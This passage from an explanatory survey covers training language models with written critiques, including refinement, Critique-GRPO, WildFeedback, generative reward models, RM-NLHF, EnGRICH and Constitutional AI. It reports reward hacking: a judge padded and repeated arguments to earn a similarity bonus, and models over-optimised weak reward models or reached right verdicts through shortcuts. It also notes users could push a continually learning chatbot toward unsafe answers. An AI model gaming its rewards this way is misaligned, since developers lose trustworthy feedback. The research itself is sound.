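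The team then trained one 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write critiques and another to edit replies. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of replies unchanged, even when the critiques described clear faults. Human editors had kept most of the words in each reply, so a model could predict most of an edit correctly by copying the original. The researchers trained a reward model to score good edits above unchanged replies and above the early edits that did not address the critiques. They then used this reward model in reinforcement learning, which stopped the copying.

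The team trained another editor on the same edits without the critiques to test whether the critiques were needed. It applied each editor to replies from Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot from Nvidia, and scored the results on two model-graded benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. AlpacaEval has mostly simple prompts, while Arena Hard has difficult ones.

| Replies | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
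|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Editor trained without critiques | **67.4** | 84.5 |
| Editor trained with critiques | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Editor trained with critiques, then reinforcement learning | 62.8 | **87.0** |

Wang and colleagues conclude that critiques don't help with simple requests but do help with hard ones, where a reply needs a specific correction and not just general polish. This is plausible and fits the finding that revision alone already improves summaries. But the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence intervals on Arena Hard extend about 1.5 points in each direction, so the intervals for the first two editors overlap. The 3-point gap on AlpacaEval is only about 1.6 standard errors.

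People also compared unedited replies with edited replies from an expanded version of the system, which drew on more replies and critiques per prompt. On 44 prompts, they preferred the edited reply 16 times and the unedited one 7 times, and rated the two about the same 21 times.

In this arrangement, the critic and the editor run while the user waits for a reply. To build the improvement into the chatbot itself, the researchers ran the expanded system on about 22,000 prompts and fine-tuned several models on the refinements. Llama 3.3's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 88.8. But the refinements started from the replies of Nemotron, which already scored 85.0, so Llama may mainly have learned to imitate a better chatbot. The same training raised Nemotron's score only to 88.4, and part of that gain came from selecting the best of several refinements.

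### Critique inside reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on refinements uses a fixed batch of texts, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new attempts. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model make several attempts at a problem and reinforces or discourages each according to its advantage, its reward minus the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

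Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, found that this happens often. After GRPO training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. When the researchers told it only that its solution was wrong, it managed to correct 7% of those problems. With a step-by-step critique written by another model, it corrected 55%. Their method, Critique-GRPO, uses such corrections in training:

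1. The model makes several attempts at a problem. Each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, along with a critique.
2. If at least one attempt is correct, training continues as in GRPO. If none is, the model reads each attempt with its critique and writes a refinement.
3. The researchers grade the refinements and add a few of them to the group, taking correct ones first.
4. Every text in the enlarged group gets an advantage, its reward minus the new average.
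5. Training adjusts the probability of each text as an answer to the problem alone, without the critique.

Suppose a group contains seven failed attempts and one correct refinement. The average reward is 1/8, so the refinement has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.125. The model can then learn from a correct solution to a problem it would otherwise have learned nothing from.

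The refinement may contain steps that the model would hardly ever have taken unprompted. To strengthen these, Critique-GRPO replaces the usual probability ratio for each token of a refinement with

ρ = p / (p + γ)

where *p* is the token's current probability without the critique and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, raising a token's probability from 1% to 2% increases ρ by 0.08, but going from 90% to 91% increases it by only 0.001. Training therefore concentrates on the unfamiliar steps.

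The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct refinements | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| Best reinforcement learning without critiques | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, told only "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, also told the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
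| Critique-GRPO with step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Critiques contribute less to these gains than the last row suggests. The researchers added the method's parts one at a time to the 42.7% version for Qwen2.5. Critiques with one randomly chosen refinement raised the score by 0.6 points, preferring correct refinements raised it by another 0.7, and the formula for ρ raised it by 3.1. The 2.5-point gap between "incorrect" and the step-by-step critiques is a fairer measure of what the critique's content adds, since both versions use the formula.

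The averages also depend heavily on small tests. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Qwen2.5 solved nine more with Critique-GRPO than with the best critique-free method. Those nine problems account for 2.8 points of the 4.4-point gain in its average.

Other methods train the model to do without the critique what it can already do with it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, first rewarded a small Llama model both for its initial attempts and for second attempts made after a critique. On most tasks, the model's first attempts became no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers then treated each second attempt as an answer to the original prompt:

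update = [R(second attempt) − average R(first attempts)] × ∇ log π(second attempt | prompt)

The choice of average matters. If a quarter of first attempts and all second attempts succeed, subtracting the second attempts' own average would leave zero, and training would stop just when the critiques were working best. Subtracting the first attempts' average leaves 0.75.

This method reached 80% accuracy on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, compared with 37% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the gain was much smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8%. Replacing the critiques with "correct" or "incorrect" gave worse results. The critic was a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so some of the benefit may come from the critiques passing on the larger model's knowledge.

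Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do not require a second attempt. The model rereads its original reply with the feedback in view and recalculates the probability of every token. Each token then gets its own advantage:

advantage = log [π(token | prompt, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | prompt, earlier tokens)]

Suppose the chatbot gave the word "ice" a probability of 30% when it wrote the burn reply, and 2% once it had the critique. The advantage is log(0.02/0.30) = −2.7, so training makes "ice" much less probable at that point. A word about running water might go from 80% to 82%, an advantage of 0.02, so training would hardly change its probability. The method locates the error from the critique alone, without an annotator having to highlight it.

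On recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% with this method, 41.2% with GRPO and 42.7% after fine-tuning on successful refinements. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus one of the model's own correct programs if it had written any. In a shorter run, the model reached 39.9% with error output alone, 42.6% with its own solutions alone and 48.3% with both. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) likewise found only modest gains from feedback alone in tasks where a model takes a series of actions, and proposes training the model to predict the feedback as well.

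Developers can also train the critic by giving each critique the same reward as the refinement it leads to, so that a critique that merely sounds astute gets no reward. Song and colleagues tried this with a model that critiqued its own answers. On mathematics problems, the model gained about as much from repeated self-correction as a model without this training. Self-correction clearly improved only when the researchers also trained the model to predict the larger model's critiques. One reward per refinement may provide too little information for a model to learn how to write critiques.

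### Right, specific and followed

All these methods depend on the critique being right. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the critiques so that each program got one meant for a different program, CodeGen-Mono repaired 4.0% of problems within ten attempts, down from 13.8%. In Zhang and colleagues' test on persistently failed problems, 60% of the step-by-step critiques were valid.

In code and mathematics, a wrong critique does limited harm because the developer can discard refinements that fail a test or reach the wrong answer. First-aid advice can't be checked this way. If an annotator wrongly wrote that the burn reply should recommend butter, a refinement that followed the critique would recommend butter, and a model that checks only whether the refinement follows the critique would approve it.

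A critique also has to identify something to change. HelpSteer3's trained critic often described a reply's quality without suggesting any improvement, and the researchers estimated that the editor typically received only about two usable critiques per reply. They had the critic write more critiques and ranked them by how often words such as "however", "lack" and "improve" appeared. Going from 2 to 16 usable critiques raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. But Chen and colleagues' refiner, a small model with 6.1 billion parameters, succeeded less often when a critique covered more bugs.

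Even a good critique helps only if the model follows it. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, while the version with 6.7 billion did so only 8.2% of the time. Newer small models are much more capable, but size still affects how well they learn from feedback. Hübotter and colleagues' method clearly beat GRPO on the larger models they tested, barely beat it on the smallest Qwen3 model, and did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

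In the summary experiment, evaluators checked whether each refinement addressed the critique's main point. About half did (49.6%), and choosing the best of five refinements raised this to 57.4%. Refinements written without the critique also addressed the point 30.8% of the time, so a developer who treats every fix as evidence that the model followed the critique will overestimate how well it follows critiques.

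### Critique that users write unasked

Users often criticise a reply in their next message, for example by writing "shorter, please" or "that function doesn't exist". Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, extracted such critique from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT:

1. GPT-4 checks each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error.
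2. When a user is dissatisfied, GPT-4 summarises what they wanted, such as concise and direct answers.
3. The conversation up to the criticised reply becomes the prompt, and that reply becomes the rejected one in a preference pair.
4. GPT-4 writes the preferred reply, with the summary as an instruction and a reminder that the reply should be safe.

About 13% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange contained a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and the researchers obtained 20,281 preference pairs. The pairs depend on the dissatisfaction labels, and GPT-4's labels matched those of human experts less well for dissatisfaction (kappa 0.50) than for satisfaction (0.69). The experts' labels matched one another's about as well as GPT-4's matched theirs.

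The team fine-tuned small models on the preferred replies and then applied DPO to the pairs. Microsoft's Phi 3 improved from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval. Most of this gain probably came from imitating GPT-4, because Phi 3 also reached 32.5% with GPT-4's replies to prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset without user critiques. Qwen 2 scored slightly higher with the UltraFeedback data (40.6%) than with the critique-based data (39.4%).

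The users' critiques helped more clearly when Qwen 2 wrote both replies in each pair itself. It scored 42.6% with the users' critiques and 38.3% with UltraFeedback prompts, where GPT-4 picked the best of its replies. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques, because the prompts also differed.

Users are about twice as likely to write feedback when they are dissatisfied, so the data overrepresents complaints. Some users also request harmful content in their complaints, for example by asking for "unfiltered" answers. Shi and colleagues relied on the safety reminder and an automatic filter, and acknowledge that these will miss some cases.

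Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply the token-by-token method directly to users' next messages, without labels or rewriting. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. With the complaint in its context, the model assigns lower probability to the words after "YES", so training discourages them. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

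The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model improved slightly on tests of instruction-following, difficult prompts and creative writing. Training on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead raised the AlpacaEval score only to 50.7% and lowered the score on difficult prompts from 14.0% to 13.4%. Selecting conversations that contain critique therefore seems worthwhile, even though the method largely ignores irrelevant messages.

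The method does not distinguish honest complaints from manipulation. A chatbot that keeps learning from its users' messages could become less safe if enough users objected whenever it refused a dangerous request. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding principles to the prompt the model uses when rereading its reply, to help it disregard such objections.

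## Written critique used to train the judge

Developers can use a critique to refine one reply, or they can train a reward model on critiques so that it learns why annotators prefer some replies and can apply those reasons to replies no annotator has seen. Most reward models output only a number, but a generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique before it gives its verdict, so developers can train it on both critiques and verdicts.

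A generative reward model comparing the burn reply with ice to the version with paracetamol might write that ice can injure burnt skin and then choose the second reply. Training on an annotator's explanation should help the model do this, but experiments have had mixed results.

### Labels and explanations for the same pairs

The closest test of labels against text is Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators scored both replies to a prompt on five qualities, chose the better reply, said how much better it was, and explained the choice in writing. The scores, choices and explanations therefore describe the same replies. After the team discarded contested pairs and ties, 6,766 pairs remained for training on choices and explanations.

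The researchers fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of this data and tested each version on RewardBench.

| What the model learned to output | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| An explanation, then a verdict on the pair | 88.1 |
| A verdict sentence, with no explanation | 88.4 |
| Only which reply is better, 1 or 2 | 90.0 |
| A score for each reply, learned from choices | 91.5 |
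| A score for each reply, learned from choices and their strength | 92.7 |
| The annotators' scores on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| The annotators' helpfulness score alone | **93.0** |

The model that wrote explanations did worst of the trained models, though it still beat the same Llama model without this training, which scored 84.0 as a judge. Training on paragraphs of human reasoning improved it less than training on a single digit improved another copy.

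Wang and colleagues suspect that judging two replies together is harder than scoring each one alone, because the model has to assess both and then compare them. The table supports this. Two of the models were trained only on which reply won, and the one that scored replies separately (with the Bradley-Terry loss) reached 91.5, compared with 90.0 for the one that judged them together.

That doesn't explain why the explanations failed to help the models that did judge pairs. The researchers suggest that a model learns why one reply is better more effectively from labels alone than from people's explanations, but the scores for RewardBench's four categories make that doubtful.

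| What the model learned to output | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation, then a verdict | 94.4 | **82.2** | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| A verdict sentence | **96.4** | 78.7 | **93.4** | 85.3 |
| Only 1 or 2 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | **90.9** |

The model that wrote explanations scored highest on difficult chat, the category closest to the training data, where a judge has to tell a great reply from a good one. If people's explanations were a poor guide to quality, they should have lowered its score there. However, its lead of 2.2 points on a few hundred comparisons could be chance, and GPT-4 rather than a person had decided some of the right answers.

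Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, accounts for 1.5 points of the 1.9-point drop from 90.0 to 88.1. The explanations can't have caused most of that loss, because the model that wrote only a verdict sentence did almost as badly. Writing "Response 1 is better than Response 2" instead of "1" apparently lowered the score more than the explanations did, and the paper doesn't discuss why.

Another result suggests that the explanations contained useful points, but that the model had trouble separating those points from their wording. Training on one explanation per pair instead of up to three lowered the score on difficult chat from 82.2 to 71.7. Three annotators who all object to the ice will phrase the objection differently, so a model trained on all three explanations has a better chance of learning the objection rather than its phrasing.

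The training loss makes this harder because, as is usual in supervised fine-tuning, it counts every token equally. If an explanation and verdict together take 70 tokens, only one of those tokens names the better reply, so most of the training goes into predicting how annotators write. A model that outputs only "1" or "2" is trained only on the verdict.

Wang and colleagues caution that their dataset was small and general, and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked. They see the explaining model mainly as an aid to human evaluators, who can read its reasons. It is slow because it writes up to hundreds of tokens per pair, while the scoring models need about as much computation as writing a single token.

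### An expert's gradings under optimisation

The replies in RewardBench are fixed, but in reinforcement learning the chatbot keeps changing and eventually produces replies that the reward model scores too highly. If training continues past that point, the reward keeps rising while the replies get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested reward models under this pressure. They studied how to train a model on work that only a few human experts can judge, using a stronger model in place of the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories written by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI safety experiments. For each text, the expert model wrote a detailed critique, considered what score the text deserved, and then graded it from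 0 to 100.

The reward model was a second copy of the small model that did the writing. In the most successful version of the method, training went as follows:

1. The expert grades several thousand texts, and the researchers fine-tune the reward model to write the same gradings.
2. The writing model trains against the reward model for several hundred steps.
3. The expert grades new texts from the improved writing model. The researchers update the reward model on these gradings, and training continues.

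The researchers also had the expert grade every text and trained the writing models directly on those scores. This raised the stories' average score by 39 points, which they took as the largest possible improvement. A cheaper method that raised it by 31 points would recover about 80% of that improvement.

| How the reward model used the expert's gradings | Writing model | Improvement recovered | Expert gradings needed |
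|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Qwen3 | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Not at all | Haiku 4.5 | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Through a rubric in its prompt | Qwen3 | up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Through a rubric in its prompt | Haiku 4.5 | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Through fine-tuning | Qwen3 | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Through fine-tuning on more gradings | Qwen3 | 100% | 3 times fewer |
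| Through fine-tuning | Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Haiku did no better with rubrics based on the expert's gradings than with its own judgement. Fine-tuning worked much better, but "20 times fewer" gradings still means roughly 7,500. If a human editor took 20 minutes to grade a story and earned $50 an hour, the gradings would cost about $125,000. Fewer gradings may not be enough, because the first rounds of fine-tuning made the reward model agree less with the expert, and agreement improved only with more data. Ye and Benton cite a 2023 paper on data-efficient alignment in which Jin and colleagues trained a critic on people's judgements.

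To test whether the written critiques mattered, the researchers trained another reward model for the stories to predict scores directly. They used as many gradings as for the version that recovered the full improvement, but left out the critiques. The writing model began to over-optimise against this reward model within 200 steps of every update. With the reward model trained on full gradings, it could train for 800 steps between updates without over-optimising.

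The researchers also tried using the expert's comments without the scores. They showed the small model a story and the expert's comments and had it write its own grading. They discarded any grading that mentioned the comments and fine-tuned the model to write the remaining ones from the story alone. This recovered about 80% of the improvement, as much as when the model also saw the expert's scores or when it copied the expert's gradings for the same number of stories. An expert who dislikes scoring stories could apparently write only comments.

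The scores-only model learned from no text and also wrote none before giving a score, so the comparison with it does not separate the effects of these two differences. Reasoning through a story's faults might protect a reward model even if its training rewards only the right score, but Ye and Benton did not test such a model. They also ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was fairly consistent, with repeated gradings of the same story typically differing by 4 or 5 points, and a group of human experts would probably vary more.

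### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Most public preference data contains choices without explanations, so developers often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. The model writes several critiques of the same pair, each ending in a verdict. Each critique gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the annotators' choice and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing in the training checks the rest of the critique.

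The same approach works well in mathematics, where a faulty derivation rarely leads to the right number. A verdict on a pair has only two possible values, so a model with no good reasons is still right half the time. Suppose 70% of a model's critiques are sound and lead to the right verdict, and the model guesses after the other 30%. The share of right verdicts is

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85

and the share of those that rest on unsound critiques is

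0.15 / 0.85 = 18%

All the right verdicts earn the same reward, so almost a fifth of the rewards go to bad reasons.

Training would still discourage guessing on average. With a mean reward of 0.85, a right verdict has an advantage of 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85, so an unsound critique has an average advantage of −0.35. Shortcuts are a more serious problem. If the unsound critiques followed a rule that is right 90% of the time in the training data, such as praising the longer reply, the mean reward would be 0.97 and their average advantage only −0.07, so training would do little to remove the shortcut.

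Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often existing models reach the right verdict on HelpSteer3 pairs for the wrong reasons. They called a critique flawed if its main arguments overlapped too little with those in the human critique. Critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. In mathematics, the models almost never gave a right answer with invalid reasoning.

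In the paper's example of the problem, the judge compared two replies about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human annotator had also chosen the first, but because the second got the history wrong.

Two people can prefer the same reply for different good reasons, so a critique that overlaps little with the annotator's may still be correct. The researchers therefore labelled 49 critiques by hand. When Gemini compared these with the human critiques, it classified 45 correctly, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini classified 42 correctly. When the models were asked whether the judge's critique was correct without seeing a human critique, Gemini was right on 36 and GPT-5 mini on 24, which is no better than a coin flip. A human critique evidently makes another critique much easier to grade, though 49 examples are too few to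 show precisely how much.

### Rewarding critiques that match human reasons

Wang and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, used this comparison in training. Their method, RM-NLHF, gives the judge the following rewards:

- 0 for a wrong verdict, whatever the critique says
- 1 for a right verdict with a critique that differs too much from the annotator's
- 1 plus a bonus for a right verdict with a similar enough critique

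Similarity is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's main arguments that also appear in the human critique) with recall (the share of the human arguments that the judge found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotator gave two reasons for preferring the second burn reply: that ice is dangerous and that paracetamol is a suitable alternative. The judge gives three: that ice is dangerous, that the second reply is warmer and that it is better organised. Only the first matches, so the judge's precision is 1/3, its recall 1/2 and its F1 0.4. The bonus requires an F1 above 0.5, so the judge doesn't get it. If it had mentioned only the ice, its F1 would have been 0.67 and it would have earned the bonus.

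The score includes precision because an earlier version used recall alone, and the judge learned to fill its critiques with arguments so that some would be right. In longer training runs, the judge also learned to repeat the same argument, so the model that measures similarity now checks for repetition first.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had a human critique. For the rest, the researchers trained another model to predict the reward from the pair and the judge's critique. They kept updating this model as the judge's critiques changed, because its predictions otherwise became less accurate. They needed the extra model because, in a trial where half the pairs had human critiques, giving the reward only on that half produced a worse judge than never giving it.

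Across seven benchmarks, the bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports 64.8% instead of 63.4%, but its average leaves out one of the benchmarks.

The gap between the two judges was much larger than the 1.9-point gain when the researchers used them to choose programs. A model wrote several solutions to each problem in HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, and each judge picked one.

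| Solutions to choose from | Judge trained on verdicts | Judge trained with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no judge needed) | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | **86.0%** |

A longer list is more likely to contain a working program, but also more likely to contain a faulty one that the judge rates highly. The verdict-trained judge did no better with longer lists and may have done slightly worse, as one would expect from over-optimisation.

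The researchers also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, one against each judge. Because the judges compare replies in pairs, the researchers ranked each group of replies to a prompt in a tournament that eliminated a reply after two defeats, then rewarded each reply according to its final rank. A group of eight needs about 14 comparisons, each with a written critique. After 100 training steps, four other models compared the two chatbots on difficult prompts. The chatbot trained against the bonus judge won 52% of the time and lost 39%, even though its replies were shorter.

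### Learning what a good critique should mention

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a single yes or no about the bonus. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of its content by turning it into a list of keypoints. Their 60,000 training pairs include 12,000 from HelpSteer3 with human critiques and 48,000 with only a choice. Training has several parts:

1. Qwen3.7-Max, a large model, derives keypoints from the human critiques. Each is a specific claim about one of the replies that a good critique should include.
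2. The researchers train a rubric writer to produce such a list from the prompt and the two replies alone, so that it also works for pairs without a human critique.
3. They train a verifier to mark each keypoint as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's critique.
4. The judge learns by reinforcement learning from its verdicts and from the verifier's marks.
5. If all eight of the judge's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, it sees one of them again with the keypoints and marks, but without the right answer. If its new attempt is correct, that attempt replaces the old one, much as in Critique-GRPO.

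With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* misstated keypoints, the critique's score is:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1 + 0.5q. For the burn replies, the keypoints might be:

- Reply A recommends ice, which can injure burnt skin.
- Reply A is right about running water.
- Reply B suggests a suitable painkiller.
- Reply B contains no harmful advice.

A critique that covers three of these points and omits the fourth scores 6/7, or 0.86, and receives a reward of 1.43 if its verdict is right. One that covers two, omits one and calls the ice helpful scores 4/7, or 0.57, and receives 1.29 if its verdict is right. Training on the verdict alone would give both critiques a reward of 1.

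The rubric writer also keeps training alongside the judge. It samples several lists for each pair and receives a higher reward for those that rank the judge's critiques in the right order. Critiques with the right verdict should always rank above those with the wrong one. For the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the human-derived keypoints also determine the order among critiques with the same verdict. After training, only the judge remains in use.

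The table shows average results on seven benchmarks. The last row is for a version in which the rubric writer's training ended before the judge's began.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques (12,000 pairs only) | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | **69.2** | **70.3** |
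| EnGRICH with a fixed rubric writer | 66.2 | 66.7 |

EnGRICH beat verdict-only training by about 3 points on both models. RM-NLHF made almost no difference in the same comparison, although its developers measured a 1.9-point gain. Li and colleagues used different models and a third as many human critiques, which may explain the discrepancy. Researchers may also tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

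The last row shows results with a rubric writer trained only on the 12,000 human-critiqued pairs. Qwen lost nearly all of EnGRICH's advantage over verdict-only training, and Gemma did slightly worse than with verdicts alone. Most of the gain therefore depended on the rubric writer's further training, which largely used pairs with a choice but no critique. Some of the gain may also have come from Qwen3.7-Max, which wrote the original keypoints and the verifier's training labels, because verdict-only training had no such help.

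But the human critiques did help. The researchers varied how many they used, from none to 12,000, while keeping the pairs and choices the same. As the number rose, the judge became more accurate and its own critiques improved.

The keypoint score also made correct verdicts more likely to come with sound critiques. Without it, 34% of Qwen's correct verdicts and 26% of Gemma's came with flawed critiques, compared with 28% and 17% for the full method. A chatbot trained against the EnGRICH judge improved from 84.8% to 87.1% on a test of strict instruction-following. The same chatbot trained against the verdict-only judge fell to 83.7%, though a drop that small could be chance.

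### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the answer is how training uses the text. Nvidia's explaining model and the imitation models in Li and colleagues' comparison had to reproduce what annotators wrote, and one of the imitation models ended up worse than with no training. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH let the judge write its critique in its own words and check whether it makes the same points as the annotators.

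Li and colleagues' results include a fairly direct comparison of these two uses. Another method they tested, RC-GRPO, used the same 12,000 human-critiqued pairs as imitation but rewarded correct verdicts for matching the annotators' reasons. It scored 65.9 with Qwen and 66.6 with Gemma, 4.5 and 1.4 points higher than imitation. Some of this advantage may come from reinforcement learning on the verdicts. The researchers did not test this by running verdict-only training on those pairs alone.

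Ye and Benton's reward model succeeded by copying an expert's gradings, so imitation can't be the whole problem. Those gradings were much easier to learn from than HelpSteer2's explanations. A single model wrote all of them, following the same instructions and grading one kind of text, and each discussed a story's strengths and weaknesses before giving a score. HelpSteer2's explanations came from about 1,000 people, who wrote in their own ways about all kinds of prompts.

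The experiments also measured different things. In Ye and Benton's story experiment, each update brought the scores-only reward model back into agreement with the expert about the current stories, but that agreement collapsed within a few hundred steps. A test like RewardBench, run right after an update, would not have detected a problem.

Ye and Benton derive an approximation for how much the expert's score should improve in one training step:

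improvement ≈ η × average of (expert's reward × reward model's advantage)

Here η is the size of the step. As long as the reward model tends to favour the texts that the expert favours, the average is positive and the texts should get better. But the researchers found that these estimates usually predicted an improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. They suggest this is because a model's writing can deteriorate very suddenly, for example by becoming incoherent or far too long. Nvidia did not train a chatbot against either its explaining judge or its verdict-only judge. If agreement on current texts is such a poor guide to the next few hundred steps, the 1.9-point difference between the two judges is weak evidence about which would be safer to train against.

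It did train a chatbot, Nemotron, against a reward model that had learned only from scores and choices. HelpSteer3's editing model later revised Nemotron's replies. Training raised Nemotron's Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0, so a reward model can withstand a lot of optimisation without learning from an explanation. Some of the improvement may come from the benchmark's model grader favouring longer replies, since Nemotron's replies also became about a quarter longer.

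Nvidia's training differed from Ye and Benton's in ways that make over-optimisation less likely. Nvidia used a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, and it penalised the chatbot for moving away from its original probabilities. Ye and Benton's story-writing model had no such penalty. Written gradings may therefore help most when the reward model is small and nothing else restrains the model in training. To test this, a developer could repeat the story experiment with the penalty added and see whether the scores-only reward model still fails within 200 steps.

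## How a model annotates in place of a person

The judges described so far learned from annotations that developers had collected. A general-purpose chatbot can annotate replies without this training if a developer explains in a prompt what to judge and how to answer.

### From prompt to verdict

To compare the burn reply that recommends ice with the one that recommends paracetamol, the prompt might contain:

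1. An instruction to compare two replies to a user's question.
2. A criterion or principle, such as "choose the reply less likely to injure someone who follows it".
3. The question and the two replies, labelled A and B.
4. An optional request to reason before answering.
5. The opening words of the verdict, such as "The answer is", for the model to complete.

Prompts for the other formats differ mainly in the criterion and the form of answer. For a binary label, the model judges whether one reply is good or bad. For a multi-part annotation, the prompt describes each level of each quality, and the model gives a score for each quality. For a written critique, the model writes what is wrong with the reply and how to improve it, and this text is itself the annotation.

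A program can read a verdict from the model's text or from its token probabilities. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.48 and "B" 0.12, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing each by their sum gives a soft label of 0.80 for "A" and 0.20 for "B", while the text alone would give only the hard label "A". Scores work the same way. If the probabilities are 10% for a 3, 50% for a 4 and 40% for a 5, the expected score is 4.3. Two replies that would both get a 4 in the text can therefore have different expected scores.

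Reasoning first can make these probabilities less useful, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model outputs it. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters score pairs of replies on four qualities. When the model reasoned first, it put all its probability on a single digit for every score in 88% of pairs. Reasoning first also made it about 15 times slower.

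Whether reasoning made the judge more accurate depends on how ties are counted. The researchers report that it made the judge less accurate, with the preferred reply getting the higher score in 73.5% of pairs with reasoning and 76.7% without it. This measure counts ties as failures, and only the reasoning version produced any (11.3% of pairs). If each tie counted as half right, reasoning would lead by 79.2% to 76.7%. The evidence for using probabilities is stronger. On RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, the judge scored 74.4% with expected scores and 69.8% with the most likely digit, both without reasoning.

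### Correcting for order

Models often favour whichever reply comes first, or whichever comes second, so developers show each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge gives reply A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.55 when it comes second. The average is

(0.80 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.675

and the developer uses it as a soft label. It can go straight into the loss that Liu, Pan and colleagues used for graded preferences, where *d* is A's lead in score:

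loss = −0.675 log σ(d) − 0.325 log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest at *d* = log(0.675/0.325) = 0.73. The reward model would have learned a lead of 1.39 from the first order alone and 0.20 from the second alone.

Hard labels lose some of this information. The judge would output "A" in both orders, so the pair would count as a clear win. If the second probability were 0.35 instead of 0.55, the two verdicts would conflict and the developer would record a tie, whereas the soft label would be 0.575, still slightly in favor of A.

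### Constitutional AI

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used model annotations in place of all human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and proceeded as follows:

1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The researchers draw a principle at random and ask the chatbot to critique its reply accordingly, for example by identifying anything unethical or dangerous.
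3. The chatbot rewrites the reply to remove the problem. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful replies.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A feedback model chooses the less harmful one according to another randomly drawn principle.
6. The researchers train a reward model on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning.

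The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The researchers found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The largest models' revisions were about as harmless without a critique as with one, though smaller models did better when they wrote a critique first.

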